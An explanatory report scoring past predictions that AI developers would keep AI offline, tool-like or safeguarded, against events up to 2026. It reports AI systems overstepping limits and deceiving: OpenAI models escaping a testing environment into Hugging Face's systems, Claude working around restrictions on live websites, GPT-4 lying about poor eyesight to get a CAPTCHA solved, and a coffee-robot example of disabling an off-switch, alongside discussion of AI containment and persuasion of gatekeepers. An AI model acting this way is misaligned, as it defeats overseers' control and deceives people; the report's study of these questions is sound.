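# Predictions that AI developers would hold back, 2010 to 2023, and what happened

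## What counts as a prediction of restraint and how each is scored

Between about 2010 and 2023, people inside and outside AI developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic predicted that developers would hold back from certain steps. They said, for instance, that developers would keep a powerful system off the internet, require a human to approve each of its actions, refuse to publish a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work, which anyone with a copy can run and alter), or keep their systems out of war. This report compares those predictions with what developers did.

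A prediction of restraint is a public claim that AI developers, or one developer, will not take a given step. By December 2026, developers had taken some of the steps they were predicted to avoid and held back from others. This matters because developers now state new limits, often called red lines, and ask governments and the public to rely on them. To check a prediction of restraint, one must first establish who made the claim and whether it was about the future.

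### Four kinds of statement

An outside forecast is a prediction by someone who does not control the decision, such as a professor who says that nobody would be foolish enough to take some step. If a developer takes that step anyway, the professor misjudged what developers want or what pressures they face. A pledge is a developer's own statement that it will not take a step, so a broken pledge is evidence about how reliable that developer's pledges are.

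A conditional commitment is a pledge to stop, or to add safeguards, if a stated condition is met. The developer can break the pledge by carrying on anyway, but it can also deny that the condition has been met, which loose wording makes easier. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) covers an example, a July 2026 dispute over a threshold that required exploits "of all severity levels". A recommendation is advice that developers should not take a step. It is not a prediction, because the person giving the advice may fully expect developers to ignore it, and developers who do so have not broken a promise.

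People easily mix advice, forecasts and commitments in conversation. In the spring of 2023, the podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology. In a few minutes of the interview, transcribed as *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, Tegmark passes on safety researchers' advice about what not to teach an AI, then a forecast that unnamed critics had supposedly made about keeping strong AI in a box. He also reports that the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind want to slow down once the work gets scary. Only this last remark resembles a developer's commitment, and it is second-hand, with no date and no condition that anyone could check.

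### How advice turns into a broken promise

Tegmark (2023) published his best-known version of the advice on 25 April 2023, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. His "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI said not to teach it to code, because coding helps a system improve itself, not to connect it to the internet, not to give it a public API (the interface through which other people's software can call on a model), and not to start an arms race. He introduced the list as "conventional past wisdom" on avoiding an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI designs ever better AI. The list is therefore a recommendation with no named author. In the next sentence he wrote that industry had shown it could not regulate itself, "by violating all of these rules".

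The complaint is partly fair, since a company can break a sensible rule it never agreed to. But the word "violating" will probably lead readers to assume that somebody had accepted the rules, and the essay names no developer who had.

Retellings went further in that direction. The actor George Takei's newsletter piece *Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI* covered the four items under headings such as "We Taught It to Code". Harrison Dupré's *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to “Don't Look Up”*, for the technology site Futurism, summarised them as things "we shouldn't have" done. In June 2023 Mo Gawdat, former chief business officer of Google's research arm Google X, told a podcast host, "We always said, don't put them on the open internet," then went on to coding and to letting AI agents work with the systems. The Singju Post transcribed the interview in *Ex-Google Officer Finally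 Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*. Because Gawdat is a former Google executive, his "we" sounds like the industry admitting that it broke its own rule.

The items on the list also vary. In the Fridman conversation, Tegmark listed code, the internet and human psychology, and said "oops" after each. He credited the warning about psychology to the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The printed list replaces psychology with the API and the arms race, and Gawdat replaces it with agents. Only code and the internet appear in every version. Lists quoted from a document do not usually vary like this, which suggests that each speaker reconstructed a body of advice from memory. The versions are good evidence that safety researchers worried about these steps before 2023, but they are no evidence that any developer had promised to avoid them.

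### Recording a claim and scoring it

Political scientists faced the same difficulty when checking whether parties kept their manifesto promises. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) counted a statement as a pledge only if it was detailed enough for a researcher to test after the election. This rule has a large effect on the measured rate of fulfilment. According to The Conversation's *Do politicians break their promises once in government?* (2019), one study of the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto put fulfilment at 69%, while a volunteer project that admitted more subjective statements put it at 29%, with a further 55% in progress.

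A usable record of a prediction of restraint gives the speaker, the date and the exact wording. It also gives the first crossing, meaning the earliest known act that the wording rules out, who committed it and how long after the prediction it happened. Small changes in wording can greatly change what counts as a crossing. In July 2023 seven companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House that applied to models more powerful than the current industry frontier. When eight more joined in September, the text applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A firm well behind the leaders was unlikely to build anything the July wording would have covered, but the September wording covered its next flagship.

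Each claim then has one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | A developer covered by the claim could have taken the step, none is known to have done so by December 2026, and the wording still stands |
| Narrowed | The developer rewrote its pledge to rule out less, before doing anything the old wording ruled out |
| Withdrawn | The developer dropped its pledge altogether, before doing anything the pledge ruled out |
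| Crossed | A developer covered by the claim took the step while the claim stood |
| Untested | No developer covered by the claim had the means or the occasion to take the step, or the stated condition never came about |

For a conditional commitment, "the step" means continuing without the promised stop or safeguard after the condition is met. An outside forecast can only be scored as kept, crossed or untested, because the developers it describes cannot amend it. Recommendations are not assigned an outcome.

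In an invented example, a company called Harrow Speech writes on its website on 1 March 2018, "We will never sell a tool that copies a living person's voice." This is a pledge because the company is describing its own conduct and sets no condition. In May 2019 a rival begins to sell such a tool. This doesn't affect Harrow's pledge, which covers only Harrow, but a journalist who had predicted in March 2018 that no company would ever sell one would have been wrong.

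On 1 September 2021 Harrow adds the words "without that person's consent", which changes the outcome to "narrowed" after three years and six months. In January 2022 Harrow starts selling copied voices of actors who have agreed to it. The new text allows this, so the outcome remains "narrowed". The entry also notes the January date, because until then Harrow had done what the original sentence promised, for three years and ten months.

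The pledge would count as crossed if Harrow had made its first sale in August 2021, before the edit. It would count as withdrawn if Harrow had deleted the sentence before selling anything. It would count as kept if Harrow had left the sentence alone and sold nothing, provided Harrow could have built the tool. For a firm that only ever made transcription software, the pledge would count as untested.

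A score of "kept" always includes a date, because a company that promises never to do something can only have refrained so far. A government that promises a hospital, by contrast, can finish building it. Older pledges have had more time to fail, which is a reason to record the elapsed time beside the outcome.

The fullest attempt to score AI companies on their promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It breaks the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and applies them to 16 companies, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The scoring required judgement, and two scorers working separately agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%. The researchers identify ambiguous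 wording as a core source of the disagreements.

A zero in their table means they found no adequate public evidence, which is weaker than finding a breach. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, which a careful firm has reasons not to discuss publicly. Some high marks are equally weak evidence. Fourteen companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no audio or image models. For those firms, "untested" is more accurate than "kept". A crossing likewise needs positive evidence of an act, so "kept" may mean only that no crossing has come to light.

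### Why a claim about every developer is fragile

Outside forecasts often take a universal form: no developer will do this. One exception refutes such a claim, and exceptions become likely faster than intuition suggests. Suppose that each of n developers takes the step with probability p over some fixed period, and that they decide independently. Each holds back with probability 1 − p, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one takes the step is therefore

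1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 20 developers independently has a 5% chance of not holding back, the chance that at least one will not hold back is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. That chance first exceeds 50% at 14 developers. For a prediction that all 20 will hold back to have a 95% chance of being correct, each developer's chance of not holding back would have to be about 0.26%, or roughly one in 390.

The expression comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which addresses a more general problem. The paper describes several agents who all want the common good and can each take some action. Each estimates the action's value with a random error, so an agent may mistake a harmful action for a beneficial one and go ahead. If the harm is as large as one standard deviation of the error, four agents are enough to bring the chance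 that at least one goes ahead to about half. The model leaves out commercial rivalry, which would give agents further reasons to go ahead.

The assumption of independence is doubtful for AI companies, which read the same research and are often subject to the same laws. Shared reasons for restraint make their decisions more alike, which lowers the chance of at least one exception for a given p. If all twenty always made the same decision, that chance would fall back to 5%. It would rise again if a start-up took the step because the large firms refused to. Imitation can add exceptions but cannot cause the first, because a developer can only copy a rival that has already taken the step.

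The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude when a universal claim fails. If each of twenty developers has an independent 5% chance of taking the step, on average one takes it and nineteen hold back, but the forecast that none would take it fails almost two times in three. We therefore need to record which developers took the step and how many did not.

### Two biases in what survives

Broken promises attract more attention than kept ones and are better remembered. *Newspapers focus at least twice as much on broken than on fulfilled* (Müller, 2020) examined over 430,000 statements about political commitments in 22 newspapers from Australia, Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom. On average, the papers mentioned broken promises 2 to 2.5 times as often as fulfilled ones. Thomson and colleagues studied 18,743 pledges from 12 countries and found that most parties that enter government keep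 a large share of theirs. If kept promises outnumber broken ones, the average broken promise must get more than 2 to 2.5 times as many mentions as the average kept one.

Readers are also biased. In two survey experiments with 13,000 and 10,000 respondents, *Asymmetric Accountability* (Naurin, Soroka and Markwat, 2019) found that broken pledges often weighed more than fulfilled ones in people's judgement of a government. All this evidence concerns politicians, so its ratios should not be applied to AI companies. The bias probably runs in the same direction for them, though, so an estimate of how often developers keep their word needs some correction for it.

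Collections made by campaigners are especially skewed toward broken promises. *Artificial Guarantees*, compiled by ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, is a collection of inconsistent statements and broken promises by AI companies and their leaders, so it excludes promises they kept by design. It also mixes possible pledges with other kinds of statements. One entry contrasts a statement that Anthropic would not work to advance the state of the art, which is a possible pledge, with the company's boast about a later model. Another contrasts the view that governments should create testing regimes with lobbying over a California proposal, which involves a recommendation to governments and possible hypocrisy. Such a list is useful for finding claims, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

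The other bias affects claims that may never have been made in the form people now remember. Many supposed predictions of restraint survive only in the recollection of opponents, who cite them to show how complacent the other side was. When Tegmark repeated the forecast about keeping AI in a box, for example, he was recalling a tweet in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled unnamed critics.

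Honest people easily misremember promises. PoliticsHome's *How Much Do Voters Care About Broken Election Promises?* describes a survey that showed 2,067 British adults ten Labour pledges, five real and five invented. Most recognised four of the real ones, but many also thought the invented ones were real, and fewer than 1% sorted all ten correctly. People who had voted for Labour's rivals on the right were the most aware of its promises. Opponents may therefore pay closer attention to promises, so their recollections are worth following up, but they can't replace the original words. If a forecast has no named speaker and no text from before the developer crossed the predicted limit, this report records it as a recollection, without an outcome.

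Some distortions make developers look better. Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove documents from their websites or put them several layers deep, and a broken pledge that disappears before anyone copies it will not be counted as a failure.

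## Keeping AI off the internet

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone on Earth. On a page of the book's online supplement, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they recall an objection they used to hear about fifteen years earlier. Sceptics said that "nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom of action". They were sure that anyone who built an advanced system would keep it in a physical and digital box, where it could affect the world only by talking to highly trained and suspicious gatekeepers.

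The page ends with a narrower version, in which nobody would be "so foolish as to just directly hook their AI up to the internet". ChatGPT had no web access when OpenAI released it in November 2022, which was compatible with the narrower version, but untrained strangers all over the world could talk to it, which the version with gatekeepers ruled out. Most retellings, including the item on Tegmark's list, are about the internet.

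Yudkowsky and Soares name no sceptic, so their recollection is the only evidence for the objection unless an earlier text records it. In 2010, fifteen years before the book, academics were beginning to publish on how to confine an advanced AI, so their papers are a natural place to look for someone who made the forecast.

### Who predicted isolation

The philosopher David Chalmers spoke in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit in New York, a conference about machines overtaking human intelligence. According to a blog report of the talk, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he proposed that developers create AI inside simulated worlds with no way out and let it evolve there into something far more intelligent than people. He considered this both the safest and the most plausible route.

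Chalmers was much more doubtful in the published version, *The Singularity* (2010). He called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless", because a system is useless unless it affects people somehow. At a minimum, people must observe it, which lets some information out. Its creators will presumably also keep some way to give it more access, including to the internet, because many of its benefits may depend on that. If the system can talk to them, it can try to persuade them, for instance by describing the diseases it would cure. Even without talking, a superintelligence that had read enough human writing could work out how to influence whoever was watching.

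Chalmers concluded that developers would have to stop information from leaking in as well as out, and that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He still recommended virtual worlds for early systems, which he thought developers had a better chance of containing. Developers of today's language models let information in from the start by training them on vast amounts of text copied from the web, so even a model with no internet connection can contain a great deal of information about people.

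If anything, Chalmers leaned towards predicting that developers would not isolate their systems. He thought it "far from clear" that anyone would be in a position to impose such constraints, and that financial, intellectual or military competition might push developers to ignore them. A commenter in an online discussion of his paper predicted that people would test systems in isolation but would not keep them there, because then nobody could use them.

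The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy took up the problem from Chalmers in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011). He defined what he called the confinement problem, reviewed existing solutions and their shortcomings, and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He hoped it might delay harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Neither paper predicted that developers would adopt the design it discussed.

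*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy, comes closer to a forecast. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system with abilities as broad as a person's. They expected that "prudent early AGI research teams" would test their creations thoroughly before using them. This prediction concerns testing rather than isolation, and it is hard to refute because a team that skipped the tests would not count as prudent. They also cautioned that testing might be unsafe, because an AGI could have reasons to tamper with its test environment or copy itself onto the internet.

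A clear pledge from a developer is just as hard to find. In August 2022, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to alignment research* that AI systems helping with safety research "don't need unrestricted access to the internet", but it did not promise to withhold that access. Eight months earlier, it had published a model that browsed the live web.

The best-known papers on confinement contain proposals, warnings and doubts, but no forecast by a named person that developers would keep advanced AI offline. That prediction may still have been a common objection in conversation. Newcomers to the subject often suggested keeping an AI in a box in informal discussions, and Yudkowsky took the suggestion seriously enough to test it. By 2002 he was playing a boxed AI in private text chats, with volunteers as gatekeepers. In the bet he describes in the supplement, he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out.

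Yudkowsky's web page about these experiments opens with an unnamed person asking why builders could not just keep an AI in sealed hardware. That person thinks developers *could* box an AI, whereas the sceptics in the 2025 recollection were sure that developers *would*. People easily confuse these two claims after fifteen years, which may be how the forecast arose, but many people may also have made the forecast without anyone prominent writing it down.

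### From WebGPT to everyday browsing

Language models were using search engines by July 2021, when Facebook released BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot that could write a search query and draw on the documents it returned. That December, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a version of GPT-3, then the company's main language model, that operated a simple text browser. At each step, the model received a summary of the question, the current page and its progress, then issued one command, such as searching Bing, following a link or quoting a passage. After at most 100 of these actions, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

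Nakano and colleagues first trained the model to imitate people using the same browser, using about 6,000 recorded demonstrations. In some experiments they then added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training reinforces those that score highly. During this stage the model acts on the live web before its behaviour has settled, and it may find tricks that no demonstrator used. For example, the researchers wrote that if the model could fill in web forms, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and training would then probably reinforce the trick.

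The OpenAI researchers judged the risk to be very low, because the browser could only send searches and follow existing links, and the model seemed far too weak to get around those limits. Following a link can still cause harm, since some badly designed websites change or delete things when a visitor opens one, but it gives a model much less power than filling in forms. For later models, the researchers wrote that as capabilities increased, "so should the burden of proof of safety" for web access, even during training. They suggested tripwire tests, which are meant to detect early on whether a model is exploiting its environment. Although this recommendation came from OpenAI's own staff, it set no threshold and did not commit the company to act.

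About fourteen months later, on 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a mass-market product that ran on an OpenAI model and searched the web as it answered. Within days, Ars Technica reported that the chatbot had called an article about its own security weaknesses a hoax. The episode did no damage, but it was a small case of outside information leaking into an AI system, which Chalmers had thought developers would need to prevent.

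On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT. One browsed the web, and OpenAI again limited it to reading pages, which the company said would reduce some risks without eliminating them. Other plugins connected ChatGPT to outside services such as Expedia and Instacart, and some of these let the chatbot carry out tasks as well as look things up.

Browsing became available to all paying ChatGPT subscribers in May 2023. OpenAI switched it off in July to protect publishers, because it sometimes displayed the full text of pages they had not meant to give away, and restored it in September. In October 2024 OpenAI launched a built-in search feature, and by the end of that year everyone with an account could use it. In January 2025 it released Operator, an agent that could fill in web forms for users. In December 2021, Nakano and colleagues had listed WebGPT's inability to do this among the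 reasons it was safe.

Anthropic waited longer to add web search. Its early product page described its model Claude as self-contained, and the Claude app had no web search until March 2025, two years after Claude's launch. Customers could meanwhile connect Claude to their own tools. Anthropic had not pledged to keep Claude offline, so adding search broke no promise, but the delay shows that a leading developer could sell a chatbot for two years without web search.

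### Why developers made the connection

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the failure of the box to what people want from AI. Their example of perfect isolation is a computer under a dozen metres of concrete that nobody may approach. An AI kept this way is safe but useless, because it cannot cure cancer or invent anything for anyone. If it may instead talk to one person, Alice, who follows its instructions for building a new technology, she will have to do many things she does not fully understand, and the AI then acts through her. On this argument, any channel that lets valuable results out can also let out harmful ones.

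They also argue that an assistant earns more if it can read email and search the web, and that a company that kept its AI tightly constrained would lose out to a more reckless competitor.

This argument is strong against total isolation but weaker against keeping AI off the internet. In early 2023 the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT, which then had no web access, had reached 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch. A system without web access can therefore be useful and popular. A browser adds a more modest benefit, chiefly current information and sources that a reader can check. Developers were weighing that benefit against a risk that looked tiny at the time.

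Nakano and colleagues measured some of the gain from web access. Human judges preferred their best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the best earlier system. On a test of questions that people often answer wrongly, 75% of the model's answers were true, a better result than GPT-3's, although the model sometimes quoted highly unreliable websites. The model had also learned from human demonstrations and ratings, so web access does not account for the whole improvement.

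Profit also doesn't fully explain why OpenAI built WebGPT. The researchers wanted the model to give references because people can check a claim against a source far more easily than they can judge it unaided. In the acknowledgements, they thanked Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, both known for work on AI safety, for suggesting the project. Careful people connected WebGPT to the internet, contrary to the assumption in the remembered objection that only a fool would do this with an AI. They did so because they were judging this particular model, which was weak.

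Other safety researchers thought this was a mistake. They argued that reinforcement learning on the live web rewards a model for acting independently where its actions have permanent effects and supervisors struggle to keep up, and that other developers would copy the method. Defenders replied that a model able to do serious harm through a browser could probably also do it through a much narrower channel, so only extreme restrictions would make anyone safer. They thought it better to get the same work from a weaker model with web access than from a stronger one without it. They also expected early failures to teach developers something while the stakes were low.

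The value of keeping AI off the internet depends mainly on how long, if at all, models can do real damage online but cannot yet break out of a closed environment. Isolation could prevent many accidents if that period lasts for years, but achieves little if it is short. In 2021 and 2022 nobody had much evidence either way, because no model was strong enough to provide it.

### The partial return of isolation in 2026

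In July 2026 two OpenAI models left their testing environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack*, 2026; PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). Hugging Face made the incident public, and about a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its unreleased models were responsible.

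This differs from launching a product with a browser, because OpenAI had set a boundary and the models got past it. The old objection claimed both that developers would try to keep an advanced AI in a box and that the box would hold. A prediction of restraint covers only the first claim, so an escape does not count as a crossing, though it does show that restraint by the developer may not be enough.

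On 9 October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Before that, it had evidently given Claude live access deliberately in at least some of them.

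OpenAI followed in November, when it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains its most capable models without live internet access. The company had paused training after a research model gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI also has its most capable models continually test the containment, presumably so that engineers can close gaps before a model exploits them.

These statements correct one detail in the supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that developers do not give AIs internet access during training. OpenAI had given WebGPT access during training in 2021, and the word "now" in its November statement suggests that some frontier training still involved live access well into 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares were right, however, that the computers used for training usually have an internet connection, since most developers rent them from cloud services. A model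 without live access is therefore less isolated than one on a machine with no network.

The 2026 incidents also bear on the dispute over WebGPT. In Anthropic's cases, Claude was using access that the company had supplied, so withholding it would probably have prevented most of them. This supports the critics, who wanted models kept offline during development. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to the defenders, who doubted that closed environments would contain strong models for long. The strength of that support depends on how well OpenAI had built the environment, and one escape is weak evidence about the best environment a developer could build.

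### Scoring the three kinds of access

The forecast that Yudkowsky and Soares remember cannot be scored, but we can still work out how well a named person would have done by predicting in 2010 that no developer would give an advanced AI live internet access. The result is about the same for training, testing and products, although what has happened since then varies considerably among the three.

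| Where the AI has live access | First clear crossing | Outcome for a forecast made in 2010 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | WebGPT, December 2021 | Crossed after at least 11 years | OpenAI trains its frontier models without live access |
| Testing | WebGPT, December 2021 | Crossed after at least 11 years | Anthropic has suspended live access in internal evaluations |
| Products | Bing Chat, February 2023 | Crossed after at least 12 years | Web search is a standard feature of the main chatbots |

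WebGPT appears twice because Nakano and colleagues gave it live internet access both during training and when they evaluated its answers. A stricter reader could start with BlenderBot 2.0, which would make July 2021 the earliest date.

Developers connected the first advanced AI to the internet, whichever system one counts as the first. WebGPT was arguably not advanced in the sense the forecast intended, and its makers would have agreed, so the forecast could still reasonably be defended in 2021. That defence no longer works, because Anthropic was giving Claude live internet access in tests in 2026, when models of that generation could break into another company's systems.

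The new limits are harder to score because they describe each company's current practice. Anthropic called its measure a suspension, which implies that access may return. If we read the two statements as pledges, both count as kept as of 5 December 2026, when Anthropic's was eight weeks old and OpenAI's was newer. Each covers only one company, and neither affects customers' web access.

For developers, keeping a model offline during training and testing is mainly an inconvenience, whereas a company that removed web search from its chatbot would probably lose customers to rivals. Testers sometimes have their own reasons to restrict access. Nakano and colleagues, for example, blocked Reddit and Quora, along with any page that closely matched the question, so that WebGPT could not copy an answer.

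Testing offline can also leave problems undetected. Anthropic learned about some of Claude's unintended actions because it had tested the model on the real web. Unless developers who test offline can build convincing imitations of the web, their customers may be the first to find out how a new model behaves online.

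## Keeping AI a tool without open-ended goals or autonomy

A developer can limit what an AI does as well as what it can access. Google Maps plans a route but doesn't drive the car, and in the early 2010s some people expected advanced AI to work the same way, giving advice that people could take or ignore. Others accepted that AI systems would take actions, but thought no competent engineer would give a powerful one an open-ended goal, or control over anything important, without tests and safeguards.

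By 2026, companies were selling AI agents, systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps without needing approval for each one. Agents are strong evidence against the first expectation but much weaker evidence against the second, because the leading developers tested their agents and added safeguards.

### An AI that only advises

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend the institute, a research group where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on AI risk. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. Karnofsky (2012) compared two programs that both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows a person the calculation,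 the action's likely effects and some alternatives, without carrying out the action.

Karnofsky observed that in practically all existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from the action and leave the action out. He suspected, without great confidence, that the same would be true of general intelligence, so a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He also distinguished a tool from an AI in a box. People who box an AI fear that it wants to get out, but a program that ranks options and displays them has no wants, so it has no reason to trick the person reading the list.

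Some people had told Karnofsky that teams would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He did not deny this, but answered that such a programmer would be ignoring the conventional wisdom that it was extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before being very sure it would do its job helpfully. He thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He also accepted that human review could be loosened gradually. A tool could request more data when it needed it, and people could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once experience had shown that the process worked.

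Karnofsky's "default picture" was therefore a forecast about technology, which he combined with advice about safety. He never predicted that developers would hold back, or that all of them would build only tools.

By 2016, Karnofsky had lost much of his confidence in the forecast. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) recalls that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents was a likely reason AI experts seemed unworried. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that he had since seen no AI researchers use a similar argument. He had also come to think that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that deep learning made it very hard to see how a system had reached its answer. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.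 But if researchers were not using the argument, few of them had probably planned to stop at tools.

### "So moronic" and "unbelievably stupid"

The psychologist Steven Pinker relied on engineers' good sense rather than a particular design. In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that stories of accidental AI takeover are self-refuting. He wrote that they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI yet "so moronic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains that still misunderstands simple instructions.

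A year later, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker repeated the argument and explained that he trusted engineers because advanced societies have become obsessed with safety. Death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. This is good evidence about frequent, limited accidents. But Pinker attributes the fall to governments and engineers learning from accident statistics, and they could not learn that way from a disaster that nobody survived.

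Pinker made his most explicit forecast in a January 2019 letter published on the blog Why Evolution Is True. He wrote that "no one would ever implement a machine with the single goal of making paperclips", a reference to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with that goal turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He pointed out that even his food processor had a safety guard. In the Popular Science article, he had written that he knew of no projects to build AGI, although DeepMind and OpenAI had both said that was their aim.

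Yann LeCun could speak with more authority about developers, because he was Facebook's chief AI scientist. In September 2019 he debated the subject on Facebook with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two other prominent AI researchers. A copy of their comments survives as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun wrote that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent and very powerful machine open-ended objectives with no safeguard terms among them. One would also have to be "rather incompetent", he added, not to have some way of adding further terms later. (His 2023 remark that people would simply not build an unsafe system rests on the same confidence.)

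LeCun was responding to an example Russell had given earlier in the debate, a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a probability q that a person will switch it off before it does. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − q. If it can disable the person first without losing any reward, its expected reward is 1. So disabling the person is the better choice whenever q is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a desire for power.

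LeCun's safeguard amounts to a penalty, c, for disabling anyone. The robot expects 1 − c if it disables the person, so it leaves the person alone if c is greater than q, the chance of being switched off. If q is 5%, any penalty above 0.05 is enough. LeCun compared this to fitting brakes to a car and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave them out.

The penalty covers only the actions its designers thought of. If the robot can lock the door to the room with the switch, and nobody has set a penalty for that, its expected reward goes back to 1. Richard Mallah, who also joined the debate, objected that there are too many such caveats to write down, and that people have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough. LeCun thought developers could add terms as problems appeared. He also proposed a second machine designed solely to neutralise the first, and said the second would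 win every time if it had similar computing resources.

LeCun gave Facebook as an example of successful correction, since the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook's platform was not especially intelligent but was extremely powerful because it reached billions of people, and that the company had given it the wrong objective. He used social media as an example again in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, where he described algorithms that learned to raise clicks by manipulating people's preferences.

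The Facebook case supports both Russell and LeCun, because intelligent people gave a powerful system a bad objective and then changed it. The disagreement depended on a point Bengio made, that mistakes by more powerful systems do more harm and leave less time to react. He suspected that a 99.9% chance of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun but not Russell. He also worried that someone might release a dangerous AI out of greed, knowing that it lacked safeguards, a possibility LeCun's argument left out.

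### The pressure to let tools act

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which has some later additions, the pseudonymous writer Gwern had already argued that tool AIs might not last, even if everyone agreed they were safer. Gwern expected agents to be both cheaper and more capable.

The economic argument starts from the time people take to check an AI's work. Suppose an AI does a job in 50 minutes and a person then spends 10 minutes approving the result. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 15 minutes, and the person's check takes up 10 of them. Dropping the check would cut the job to 5 minutes, while keeping it means the job can never take less than 10, however fast the AI becomes. So as AI gets faster, a company gains more by dropping the check and loses more to competitors that have already dropped it.

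People may also stop being useful as checkers. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because the human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. A check by someone who understands less than the system does may slow the work without making it safer.

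The argument about ability is that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best possible agent should be at least as capable as the best possible tool if it has enough data to learn when to do so. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which software to use can also often learn more from the same resources.

Gwern conceded that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, or stop it in places, but expected the pressure to adopt them to remain. The argument about price has held up better so far. OpenAI built GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT mostly by training them to predict a fixed body of text, which is much closer to how one would train a tool. Both were remarkably capable. Reinforcement learning on long tasks contributed a large share of the gains only later, particularly from 2024. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus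 agent AGI prediction* (2023), an online discussion from that April, one participant credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

### From Auto-GPT to a day's work

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 30 March the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that turned GPT-4 into an agent. A user entered a goal, and the program prompted GPT-4 to propose a step, such as searching the web, writing a file or running code. The program then carried out the step, sent GPT-4 the result and prompted it for the next one. By default the user had to approve every step. A "continuous mode" removed this requirement, but the instructions included a warning not to use it.

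Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops and finished little, but it exposed a weakness in Karnofsky's scheme, which is that other people can add the part of a program that acts if its developer leaves it out. GPT-4 only produced text, and Richards needed about two weeks to add software that acted on it.

OpenAI had foreseen this. Its safety report on GPT-4 describes how, before release, outside testers connected early versions of the model to a similar loop to see whether it could gather resources and copy itself. They found it ineffective at both. During these tests, GPT-4 persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out, by pretending to have poor eyesight.

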